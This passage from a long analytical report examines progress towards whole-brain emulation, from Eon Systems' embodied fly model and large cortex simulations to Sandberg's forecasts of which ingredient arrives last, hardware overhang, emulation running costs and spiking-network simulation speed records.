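In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body. Its video showed a fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean itself and starting to eat. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, chief executive Michael Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives 95% for the earlier brain model's predictions of motor behaviour. Neither percentage is very informative without a list of the behaviours tested and a rule for scoring them.

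Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is a more careful account. The system repeats four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. Software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
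4. Controllers that already know how to perform these movements work the body's 87 joints for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The body and its walking controller came from NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation based on X-ray scans of a real fly. Eon used only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and the team chose by hand some of the links between those neurons and the body's movements. They also added Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, but they describe its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

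The brain model therefore does much less than the video suggests. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's model includes none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The script would make the simulated fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

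A team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton made a similar point in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They attached a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected in this way might also make the fly walk. Shiu, who now works at Eon, accepts that Eon's system is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

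The sphinx is a good warning, but it isn't a direct test of Eon's fly. The sphinx's translating network learned to use whatever the worm neurons did, while Eon says it set its links by hand and used separately trained controllers. The sphinx experiment also lacks some controls. Peer reviewers asked the team to repeat it with shuffled wiring and with a random network. One reviewer added that worm circuits produce rhythms for crawling, which the training may have adapted for walking, so the result might not be complete nonsense.

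Eon could run the shuffled-wiring test on its own fly. I expect shuffling would disrupt the fly's choice of behaviour, since the path from sugar to feeding depends on particular connections. But the legs would still move convincingly whenever the walking controller received a command, because the skill of walking isn't in the connectome model.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

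### Mouse and human-scale models

Models of mammalian brains are much larger, but there is no complete connectome to base them on. The most detailed is a mouse cortex that a Japanese and American team simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer in 2025. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* gives its size as almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. The team built it from databases of mouse cell types and the connections between regions, so it doesn't reproduce the wiring of any individual mouse.

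The simulation reproduces a cortex at rest and divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. According to the Allen Institute, it captures the flow of ions and the changing voltage along each cell's branches. Computing one second of activity took up to 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators. He also warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

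Reports about a human-scale simulation on the European supercomputer JUPITER need more caution. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that researchers had shown that the machine could run a network with the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. In the underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), that size is an extrapolation. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons, about 1% of the cortex's total, and 2.6 trillion synapses, and it ran on a different supercomputer, Leonardo.

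To estimate the needs of larger networks, they had four processors build their own shares of a network as if thousands of others were building the rest. This tests whether the network would fit in memory, but no spikes travel through it. The connections were also random, so even a full-size network would match the cortex in its number of neurons and connections but not in how they are arranged.

A Chinese team has since run a network larger than the one planned for JUPITER. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. The team used MRI scans to divide the neurons among about 20,000 small regions and to set how likely the regions were to connect. Within those limits, they drew the strengths and delays of the synapses at random. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire, and the synapses never change.

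The simulation produced steady firing under normal settings and more irregular, clustered firing under settings meant to represent epilepsy. The simulation could be useful for studying seizures, but its network contains nobody's memories and performs no task. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they think there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

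Their software can avoid storing the synapses by regenerating each one from a random seed when a spike arrives. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Regeneration works because the synapses are random and fixed. A real person's synapses come from a lifetime of growth and learning, so no short seed would regenerate them. An emulation would have to store them and update them as it learned.

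| Model | Neurons | Wiring | Behaviour or activity reproduced | Learning and neuromodulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain (2024) | About 140,000 | One fly's connectome | Feeding and grooming pathways | None |
| Eon's embodied fly (2026) | About 140,000, plus a visual model | The same connectome | A few behaviours, with ready-made movements | Largely missing |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | Almost 10 million | Built from databases | Resting activity | None |
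| Random network on Leonardo (2025) | 230 million | Random | Average firing rates | None |
| Human-scale network on LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | Statistical, from MRI | Resting and epilepsy-like activity | None |

The models with the most neurons have the least accurate wiring, so size is a poor measure of progress towards emulation. Missing plasticity is especially serious for a human emulation, because with fixed synapses it might hold a short conversation but couldn't form lasting memories or learn a job. A better scan isn't enough to add plasticity, because a scan records how strong the connections were at one moment and doesn't directly show the rules by which they change.

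### The insect milestone

Bostrom wrote that emulating an insect's brain would let us estimate how hard it would be to scale up to humans. This is sensible because a team that had emulated a fly would know which level of detail was enough, how many cell types it had to measure and how well it could infer the rest. It could then work out what the same methods would require for a human brain, which has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

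The fly models don't meet this test yet. They leave out too much to count as emulations, and their failures are hard to interpret. If a model fly can't find its way back to food, its neurons may be too simple, its connection strengths may be wrong, or it may lack a necessary chemical signal. The resources needed for a human emulation depend on which explanation is right.

Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed success criteria and validation metrics. A reasonable test for the fly would require the model to predict neural recordings that its builders didn't use to fit it, respond correctly when experimenters silence or stimulate chosen neurons, and lose these abilities when experimenters shuffle its wiring. The test should also include behaviours that depend on memory, because a model without plasticity ought to fail on them.

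Researchers could soon add some of the missing pieces. Maps that include the nerve cord now exist, so a future model could replace some of Eon's ready-made controllers with the fly's own circuits. These circuits seem to matter a lot. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a nervous system in which many local circuits share control of behaviour. The parameters for learning and neuromodulation will probably take longer, because researchers have to measure them in living animals.

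Even a complete fly emulation would leave part of Bostrom's question open. Researchers can recognise many of the same neurons from one fly to the next, so they can measure a cell in one fly and use the result in a model of another. Human cortical neurons don't match up one to one between people, so a method that relied on pooling data from thousands of flies might scale badly to a single human brain, however much computing power was available.

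For now, the fly models show that simple neurons with real wiring can predict some short pathways from sensation to movement. They also show that computing power isn't the obstacle to emulating a fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one graphics processor can already simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system. If researchers found the missing parameters and simple neurons proved to be enough, they could run thousands of emulated flies on existing machines.

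## Spare computing power when the first emulation runs

For the fruit fly, cheap computers came first, and researchers are still looking for the model's parameters. A human emulation also needs a scan, enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model, and a computer to run it. These may become available in a different order, and the order largely determines how much easy improvement is left when the first emulation works.

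Suppose affordable computing power is the last requirement to be met. The scans and neuron models have been ready for years, and the project is waiting for computers to get cheaper. In the meantime, its programmers have a strong reason to make the code more efficient, since halving the running cost would bring the launch forward. When the emulation first runs, the project can barely pay for it. A second copy would cost as much to run as the first, and the programmers have already made most of the easy optimizations.

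If the last missing piece is the rule by which synapses change with experience, computers will have kept getting cheaper while neuroscientists looked for it. When they find it, the project can start thousands of copies that week, and its code may be inefficient because nobody needed it to be fast. If scanning is the last piece instead, cheap computers would also be plentiful, but the code might be more efficient because modellers would have had years to practise on animal brains.

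Spare computers and wasteful models are partly interchangeable. Let *H* be the computing power a project can get hold of, *c* the amount its first emulation uses, and *m* the amount that the leanest workable model would use. Then

$$\frac{H}{m} = \frac{H}{c} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

*H/c* is the number of copies the project can run on the first day, so a value well above one means a hardware overhang. *c/m* is the saving that simplification could still bring. Suppose two teams can each get 10²² operations per second (*H*), and the leanest model needs 10¹⁸ (*m*). A team that builds the lean model first can run 10,000 copies immediately. A team whose first model uses all its computing power can run only one copy, but could still make a 10,000-fold saving. The second team could then also run 10,000 copies, but only after a lot of design work, so its recalcitrance is higher.

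If computing power is the last requirement to be met, *H/c* is close to one. *c/m* could still be large if the builders included details they didn't need, but a team waiting for hardware has a strong motive to find those details beforehand. Bostrom's expectation of easy gains after the first emulation therefore depends mostly on scanning or neuroscience coming last.

### Which ingredient comes last

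Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely each order is. The model sets four conditions for emulation: computers must be powerful enough to simulate a brain at the necessary level of detail, some project must have the budget to buy them, a technology must be able to scan at least one human brain at that level, and neuroscientists must know enough to turn the scan into a running emulation.

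Sandberg ran a Monte Carlo model of 100,000 scenarios, drawing the uncertain quantities at random for each one and counting the outcomes. Each scenario had a level of detail, usually close to the electrophysiology level, and a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also had a forecast of computing power per dollar, made by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. Serious scanning research began within the next 30 years and took about a decade, give or take another decade. Neuroscience research started at the same time, but its duration varied much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrived once scanning, neuroscience and hardware were all ready.

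Sandberg ran the model with two historical datasets on computing, one from Koh and Magee and an older one from Nordhaus.

| Result | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Median arrival date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |

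The top three rows must be shares of only the scenarios in which emulation arrives, because with the Nordhaus data more scenarios fail for lack of hardware than the hardware row contains. This probably explains much of the difference between the columns. The Nordhaus curves level off at a lower computing power, so many scenarios in which emulating a brain takes a lot of computing power never succeed and are not counted. Had the curves leveled off higher, these scenarios would have succeeded late, with hardware as the last ingredient.

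A third version used an exponential curve that never levels off. The curve followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster growth after 2000, so the median arrival date moved to 2115 and hardware was usually the last requirement to be met. The most likely bottleneck therefore depends on the choice of past data and the curve fitted to them. Sandberg calls the shares highly model-dependent and describes many of the inputs as personal guesses.

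The model also treats the ingredients as more independent than they are. Cheap computing helps with tracing neurons and fitting parameters, and a good scanner gives neuroscientists better data, so a breakthrough in one area would tend to make the others arrive sooner. That should narrow the gaps between arrival dates and shrink the largest overhangs.

### How many copies a million dollars buys

For each scenario, Sandberg counted how many emulations $1 million of hardware could run when emulation arrived. Emulations start to compete with human workers at a price of roughly $1 million each.

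When hardware comes last, the number of emulations is always between 0.001 and 1, because the project has just spent between $1 million and $1 billion on a single copy. This limit doesn't apply when scanning or neuroscience comes last. At least half of those scenarios stay below 1,000 emulations, but the top quarter reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶.

These extreme figures come from cases where the brain turns out to be simple and computers have improved for decades while neuroscience stalled. Sandberg is unsure how plausible they are, and the hardware projections give good reason for doubt. In the most optimistic 5% of the hardware curves, one dollar in 2100 buys at least 3 × 10⁵² operations per second. The same paper cites a physical estimate that a computer storing one bit per atom could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. At that rate, a dollar would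 have to buy at least three trillion kilograms of computer.

The model's result that large overhangs can come fairly early is more believable. Emulation tends to arrive sooner when scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met than when hardware is, partly because the model assumes that research starts within 30 years.

The order also affects how much warning people get. Bostrom makes this point too, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another of Grace's guides. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will emulate smaller animals first, and it will be clear that emulating humans only requires scaling up. If neuroscience is the bottleneck, the breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure, when few people are still paying attention. If scanning is the bottleneck, Sandberg suggests that only a few brains might serve as templates for a large number of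 emulations.

### Software that arrives late

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) had already argued in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* that takeoff would be faster if the software came late. They were responding to a common forecast that computers would soon match the brain's processing power and that human-level AI would follow within a couple of decades. Sandberg (2010) explains their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer*.

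If AI is limited by hardware, the first human-level system will run on about the biggest computer its builders can afford. They can't run many more copies until they get more hardware, so progress at the start is only about as fast as Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computing). If AI is limited by software, hardware will keep improving past the point where it would have been enough. When somebody writes the software, they can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Someone pessimistic about software should therefore expect a late but sharp takeoff, and *Why early singularities are softer* says it is hard to make a coherent case for a late and smooth one.

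The main evidence was that computing capacity had grown a billionfold between 1970 and 2010, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without comparable gains in AI. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that progress in AI depended on a sequence of rare insights, which extra staff couldn't speed up much. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand people working for ten years.

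AI researchers have since gained a lot from using more computing power, so this account looks weaker for AI than it did in 2010, but it fits emulation better. Faster computers allow a more thorough search for parameters, but they can't replace missing recordings of synapses. *Why early singularities are softer* says that a hardware overhang could apply to emulations if neuroscience stalls. It suggests working harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that emulation arrives while computing is still expensive.

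This advice assumes that computers will keep getting cheaper. If prices levelled off, another ten years of failed neuroscience would add little to the overhang. If prices kept falling, the overhang would keep growing. *Superintelligence 27*, a later guide in the same series, lists some of the consequences of a larger overhang: people would have less opportunity to respond during the transition, and small projects, which may care less about safety, would be more likely to win.

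### Would anyone leave the computers unused?

There may be no spare computers left when the first emulation runs, just as there may be no easy improvements left. AI developers buy more hardware as soon as it pays, usually long before their systems reach human level, and emulation projects would presumably do the same.

The usual reply is that a partly working emulation may be worth very little. A comment under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes emulation as stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked store, its neighbours could spend years getting better at picking locks without gaining any nanotechnology, and then get all of it in one day.

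Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, similarly treats early emulations as black boxes. Their owners can run a whole mind, but they can't extract the part that handles music and sell it separately, or combine parts of different minds. If a model that is nine-tenths right can't do any job, nobody will rent computers to run a thousand copies of it, and demand for computers will jump when the last tenth is in place.

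Whether that is true depends on which tenth is missing. If the connection strengths are badly wrong, the model may produce only noise or seizures. But if everything works except long-term learning, it might manage ten minutes of sensible conversation, and a company could restart it from the same saved state for every customer. This would be unpleasant, but it could be profitable. The company would then start buying chips and making its code more efficient well before anyone had a complete emulation, leaving less slack when one arrived.

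The objection is also stronger against a project's own computers than against the world's. In Hanson's account, the leading team starts with the highest fidelity its computers can support, so if it had a thousand times the computing power it needed, it might use all of it to simulate ion channels and protein concentrations. In the equation, *H/c* would be one and *c/m* would be a thousand. The slack would then be in the model's unneeded detail, and freeing it would take work.

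### What one emulation would cost to run

The usual unit for counting AI hardware is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. According to a 2026 estimate, one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, or newer chips with the same total computing power. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the H100s would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

The estimate starts from Zanichelli and colleagues' five-compartment neurons and adds the synapses, which need far more computing. Updating 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second brings the total to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would take about 209,000 H100s even if the chips never had to wait for data. A typical neuron fires only a few times a second, so most of these updates change nothing, and better code could skip them.

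Memory then becomes the main limit. If the emulation can learn, each synapse needs roughly 20 bytes to record its strength, target and recent activity. For 170 trillion synapses, this is about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the synapses fill about 44,000 chips (rounded to 40,000 in the estimate).

To run on 10,000 chips, the emulation would have to fit in about 1 petabyte. At 20 bytes per synapse, the project would have to delete about 70% of the synapses, starting with the weakest. This might work because many synapses are very weak, but nobody has tried it on a biologically detailed brain simulation. The top of the range is the better guess for a first emulation, and even that could be too low. If the model also had to track some of each synapse's chemistry, and so needed 100 bytes per synapse, one emulation would need about 210,000 chips and cost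 about $425,000 an hour.

The estimate also assumes much better software than anyone has demonstrated at this scale. In 2024, researchers ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, and each second of activity took about 120 seconds to compute. If speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, running in real time would take about 1.7 million of them. Differences between the chips may explain part of the gap, but the 2024 neurons were also simpler than the ones in the estimate.

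Present chips also seem to limit an emulation's speed to around five times human speed. Hanson assumed a far higher limit, with cost rising roughly in line with speed up to about ten million times human speed. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and all the chips must exchange signals before the next step begins. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step, and the neurons' calculations take about 11 of those. At ten times, they have 10 microseconds, which isn't enough even for the calculations.

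However, running the emulation at five times human speed may cost nothing extra. Memory determines how many chips it needs, so at normal speed their processors are idle most of the time. An owner paying $40,000 an hour could get five hours of thought in that hour, at $8,000 each.

These figures suggest that hardware won't be the last requirement to be met. Renting 20,000 chips for a year costs about $350 million, which is within the largest budgets in Sandberg's model, while human-scale scanning and neuroscience are a long way off. But the conclusion depends heavily on how detailed the emulation must be. The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario put the world's stock at about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Together, they could perform about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations per second in the ordinary arithmetic that a brain simulation needs. That is about a quarter of what Sandberg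 and Bostrom's roadmap estimates for one emulation at the electrophysiology level.

### How many emulations the world could run

Dividing the 40 million chips by the needs of one emulation gives the following numbers.

| Chips per emulation | Rent per hour | Emulations on every chip | Emulations on 1% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (most synapses deleted) | $20,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
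| 40,000 (all synapses kept) | $80,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 210,000 (100 bytes per synapse) | $425,000 | 190 | 2 |

The division gives a slightly high result. Forecasters usually count H100-equivalents by processing speed, but an emulation mainly needs memory, so a newer chip with three times the speed and only twice the memory would count as three H100s but do the work of two. AI chips also get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers. A brain simulation can't use these circuits because its signals are sparse and irregular, so it gets only about an eighth of an H100's headline speed.

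A thousand extra minds working at up to five times human speed wouldn't greatly increase the world's supply of labour. An emulation would also cost $8,000 per hour of thought, which is 40 times the roughly $200 an hour that a senior professional costs, or 200 times if the emulation runs only at human speed. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that an emulation has little direct value if it costs more than any human wage.

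People might build the first emulation while emulations are still far too expensive to be useful. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, his essay for the 2008 debate, James Miller expected it to run on rented computers, perhaps ten times slower than a person, for the sake of prestige. A group with $300 million could rent $3 billion worth of off-peak hardware for a thousand hours, enough to prove that the emulation worked. At the 2026 estimate, a thousand hours would cost only $20 million to $80 million. Renting makes such an early emulation more likely. There might then be enough chips in the world to run a thousand copies, but nobody willing to pay for a second one.

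Shulman considered a later stage, when an emulated engineer costs less than a human one. A government could then give the project a large share of the country's server farms, letting it run "many millions of copies" immediately. As a rough check, the world's present stock of 40 million chips would rent for $80 million an hour, at $2 per chip. When an hour of emulated work first costs $200, those chips could support 400,000 emulated workers. To support four million, the cost would have to fall to $20 an hour.

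This calculation depends only on the number of chips, their rent and the wage, not on how the emulation works. With a tenth of the world's chips, a project at the break-even point would have 40,000 emulated researchers, far more than the thousands of people Shulman imagined building the first emulation. They could still greatly speed up the research, but the millions of emulated researchers would have to come later, from cheaper emulations or more chips.

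### Once the spare chips are in use

Other people are already using the 40 million chips, mostly for AI, so a project that wants a large share has to outbid them, unless a government seizes the chips on its behalf. The rent of $2 is a reasonable guess for the first few emulations, but trying to rent ten million chips at once would drive it up. If it rose to $8, the same money would run only a quarter as many emulations.

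Hanson's 2008 scenario deliberately left out other kinds of machine intelligence, but an emulation that arrived now would have many such rivals. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same chips could run 200 copies.

At the break-even point, an hour of emulated work uses 100 chips and earns $200, so the emulation's owner can pay at most $2 per chip-hour. If an AI system could do the same job on 16 chips, its owner could pay up to $12.50. The AI's owner would then outbid the emulation's owner for chips, except when the customer specifically wants a human mind or a particular person's. A large stock of chips is therefore an overhang for emulations only if they earn more per chip than whatever is already running.

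Custom chips could help by replacing the circuits that a brain simulation can't use with ordinary arithmetic circuits, memory and faster links between chips. Adding memory alone wouldn't help much. With four times the memory per processor, a 20,000-chip emulation would fit on 5,000 chips, but running it at normal speed would keep those processors busy, so it could no longer run several times faster for the same price. The owner could run more copies, but would get roughly the same amount of thought from each processor.

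The savings from a better chip design are hard to estimate because nobody has settled which neuron model the chip would have to run. The gain also comes mostly once, because after the chip matches the model, further progress has to come from the same slow manufacturing improvements that everyone else relies on. A later simplification of the neuron model could also make a specialised chip obsolete.

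Building chip factories is slower still, because a plant takes years to construct and bring up to full production. Emulated engineers could shorten the design work more easily than the construction. Until new plants are running, the chip supply grows at the rate the industry had already planned. *AI 2027* forecasts that the world's stock will rise from 40 million to 100 million H100-equivalents during 2027. At that rate, new chips alone would take a year to multiply the number of emulations by 2.5, whereas the original spare computing power might have multiplied it by a thousand in a week.

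Recalcitrance for adding copies therefore stays low only until the affordable chips run out. Better software can still let existing chips run more emulations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise points out that the software of AI systems in general can be improved without building new factories.

A large stock of chips also makes each software improvement more valuable, as Shulman argued in 2008. If programmers cut the hardware needed per copy by a fifth, a project with 2,000 emulations can run 500 more, while a project with only one frees just a quarter of the hardware it needs to run a second copy.

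## Making the simulation code run faster

A project can reduce the hardware each copy needs without changing the brain model. Programmers can rewrite the code, or engineers can build a chip suited to it, so that the same simulation costs less to run. This is probably the easiest kind of improvement, partly because the result is fairly simple to check, since the new version should behave as the old one did.

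For years, teams have competed to speed up simulations of a small test network, the cortical microcircuit that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. The wiring is random but follows measured connection rates between cell types, and the synapses never change. Simulating one second of activity took a computer several minutes in 2014, but by October 2026 the fastest machine could do it in 44 milliseconds.

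Researchers report these speeds as a real-time factor, which is the time the computer takes divided by the time it simulates. A simulation with a factor of 0.5 runs twice as fast as real time. The 2026 record is 0.044, or 22.7 times as fast as real time.

### One step of a simulation

A microcircuit simulation moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so one simulated second takes 10,000 steps. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, who set the record, divide each step into four phases:

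1. Each processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and notes which of them have fired.
2. The processors pack the identity numbers of those neurons into short lists.
3. They exchange the lists.
4. Each processor looks up the synapses of every neuron on the lists it has received, and adds each synapse's strength to the target neuron's input.

Signals take time to travel along an axon, so in the fourth phase the processor stores each input in a slot for the step when it should arrive.

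A neuron in the microcircuit fires about 3.2 times a second on average, so about 25 neurons fire in each step. Each has about 3,880 targets, which makes roughly 96,000 deliveries per step. These take much longer than the 77,169 neuron updates, although there are only about a quarter more of them. During the updates, a processor goes through its memory in order and can fetch the next values in advance. During delivery, it often has to wait for data because a firing neuron's targets could be anywhere in memory. Schöfmann and colleagues found that delivery took the most time of any phase and updating took the least.

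*NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) describes a machine where this traffic is easy to follow. The machine's memory holds a list of each neuron's outgoing synapses, at 8 bytes per synapse. When a neuron fires, the machine fetches that neuron's list and sends the entries around a ring of processing cores. Each core keeps the entries addressed to its own neurons and passes on the rest. After the last spike of each time step, a marker travels around the ring and signals to every core that the step is over.

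The synapses also take up most of the memory. Schöfmann and colleagues use seven bytes for each one: four for its strength, two for its target and one for its delay. For 300 million synapses, that comes to about 2.1 gigabytes.

Finally, every processor has to wait for the slowest one. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) counted an average of 17 excitatory and 8 inhibitory spikes per step, but peaks of 55 and 38. The work is also uneven within a step. On the record-holding machine, the average thread (one stream of instructions) delivers signals to 2.7 synapses per step, while the busiest handles about 18. The step takes 4.4 microseconds, or roughly 8,000 ticks of the processor's clock. Very little of that time can be spent on arithmetic, and the rest goes on finding data, moving it and waiting.

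### Ways to save time and memory

The biggest saving comes from leaving silent synapses alone. A program that updated all 300 million synapses in every step would do about 3,100 times as much synaptic work as one that visits only the synapses of neurons that have just fired. All the leading simulators already work this way, so the first emulation probably would too. (Synapses that learn may also need updating between spikes, unless modellers can write the learning rule so that a synapse catches up when the next spike arrives.)

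For a human emulation, even this large saving in computation would only reduce the number of H100 chips needed from about 209,000 to 40,000, because the synapses still have to fit in memory.

A better memory layout reduces the waiting. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and they lose time whenever the data they need isn't there. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran the microcircuit on 64 of a computer's 128 cores in two ways. Packing the work onto neighbouring cores, which share caches, produced a miss rate of 43%. Spreading the work out reduced the rate to 25% and made the simulation run faster than real time on half the cores, but drew almost twice as much extra power as packing it together. Using all 128 cores was fastest and used the least energy, because the job finished sooner.

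Schöfmann and colleagues went further by using Graphcore chips, which can run the simulation without slow external memory. Each of the 5,888 cores has 624 kilobytes of its own memory next to it. The team arranged the cores in a grid, so that each core stores only the synapses from one group of neurons to another and receives only the spikes that might be relevant to it. Using more source groups shortens the lists each core has to search but spreads the work less evenly, and 16 groups was the best compromise.

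Programmers can also store numbers less precisely. Using 16 bits instead of 32 for each synapse's strength would shrink the synapse from 7 bytes to 5. Schöfmann and colleagues tried this, and the network still passed the standard accuracy tests. But it ran no faster, because the chip handles at least 32 bits at a time and repacking the numbers cancelled the gain.

Those tests are too weak to show that rounding would be safe for an emulation. They compare firing rates, firing irregularity and the correlations between neurons. In *Constructive community race*, a review of the microcircuit work, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out that replacing every synapse's strength with its group's average leaves the correlations unchanged. A person's memories presumably depend on differences between individual synapses, so an emulation could lose many memories and still produce the right correlations.

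The other savings come from choosing or building different hardware. Graphics processors have thousands of small cores and fast memory, which suit the neuron updates very well but the scattered spike deliveries less well. Neuromorphic chips imitate some feature of the brain in their circuits. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, has a router on each chip that can send one spike to many destinations at once. Other teams use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

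BrainScaleS, a machine from Heidelberg, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit and runs 10,000 times faster than real time. But it has room for only 43 million synapses, so it has to run a shrunken version of the microcircuit. Custom hardware is also slow to change. A new neuron model can require a new FPGA design, while on the Graphcore chips it adds only seconds of compiling. A project still experimenting with its brain model might reasonably prefer the more flexible machine.

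### A decade of speed records

The table gives the real-time factor and energy use of the full microcircuit on different machines. A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike to one target. Senk and colleagues compiled the results up to 2023.

| Year | Machine | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 supercomputer nodes with ordinary processors | 2.47 | 9,940 |
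| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4,400 |
| 2018 | Graphics processor (Tesla V100) | 1.84 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.00 | 600 |
| 2021 | Graphics processor (RTX 2080 Ti) | 1.06 | 250 |
| 2021 | Graphics processor (Titan RTX) | 0.70 | Not reported |
| 2022 | 2 nodes with ordinary processors | 0.53 | 480 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGA nodes | 0.25 | 284 |
| 2023 | Graphics processor (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 74 |
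| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 | 48 |
| 2024 | 1 FPGA | 0.79 | 21 |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore chips | 0.044 | 13 |

The energy figures are only roughly comparable, because some teams measured power at the wall socket, while the Graphcore figure covers only the chips. In 2026, Al Hafiz and Podobas also ran the full network on two FPGAs, with a real-time factor of 0.83.

From 2018 to 2023, the best real-time factor fell 37-fold, so speed roughly doubled each year. Over the next three years, the factor improved by only about 11%. Later teams also used far less hardware, so this slowdown isn't clear evidence that recalcitrance rose sharply. The 2023 machine had 35 boards and the 2026 machine has four chips, so speed per device rose about tenfold, though the Graphcore chips are far more modern. For an owner who wants many cheap copies, speed per device matters more than the record. Recalcitrance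 can't be calculated from the table because nobody has counted the researcher-years behind each result.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better code. Kurth and colleagues measured a tenfold gain over an earlier study, but both the program and the processors were newer. Running the old code on the new machine would help separate the two effects, but Senk and colleagues report that even versions of the simulator from a few years ago are surprisingly hard to run on recent hardware.

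Between 2018 and 2021, the program GeNN became 2.6 times faster on graphics processors made with the same 12-nanometre process. By 2023, it was another 2.6 times faster on a 5-nanometre chip. Better code probably accounts for much of the first gain and better hardware for much of the second, but the comparison is rough because both the cards and the program changed each time. Differences between versions of the code can also affect speed on ordinary processors. *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023) gives such differences as the likely reason two teams measured different speeds.

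Across all the ordinary and graphics processors, Senk and colleagues found that the real-time factor fell roughly with the square of the manufacturing process size, as it would if speed followed the number of transistors on a chip. Hardware alone could therefore explain most of the trend, and Schöfmann and colleagues likewise conclude that the gains largely follow hardware.

SpiNNaker is the clearest example of a gain from software. In 2018, it ran the microcircuit 20 times slower than real time, and a year later the same type of chip ran it in real time. The later run used twice as many boards, so the gain per board was about tenfold. Originally, each core updated its own neurons and also handled every spike that reached them, and some cores received more than 300 messages per step from simulated background input alone. Rhodes and colleagues divided these jobs among groups of cores. They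 also chose better starting voltages, because the old ones made over 4,000 neurons fire in the first step.

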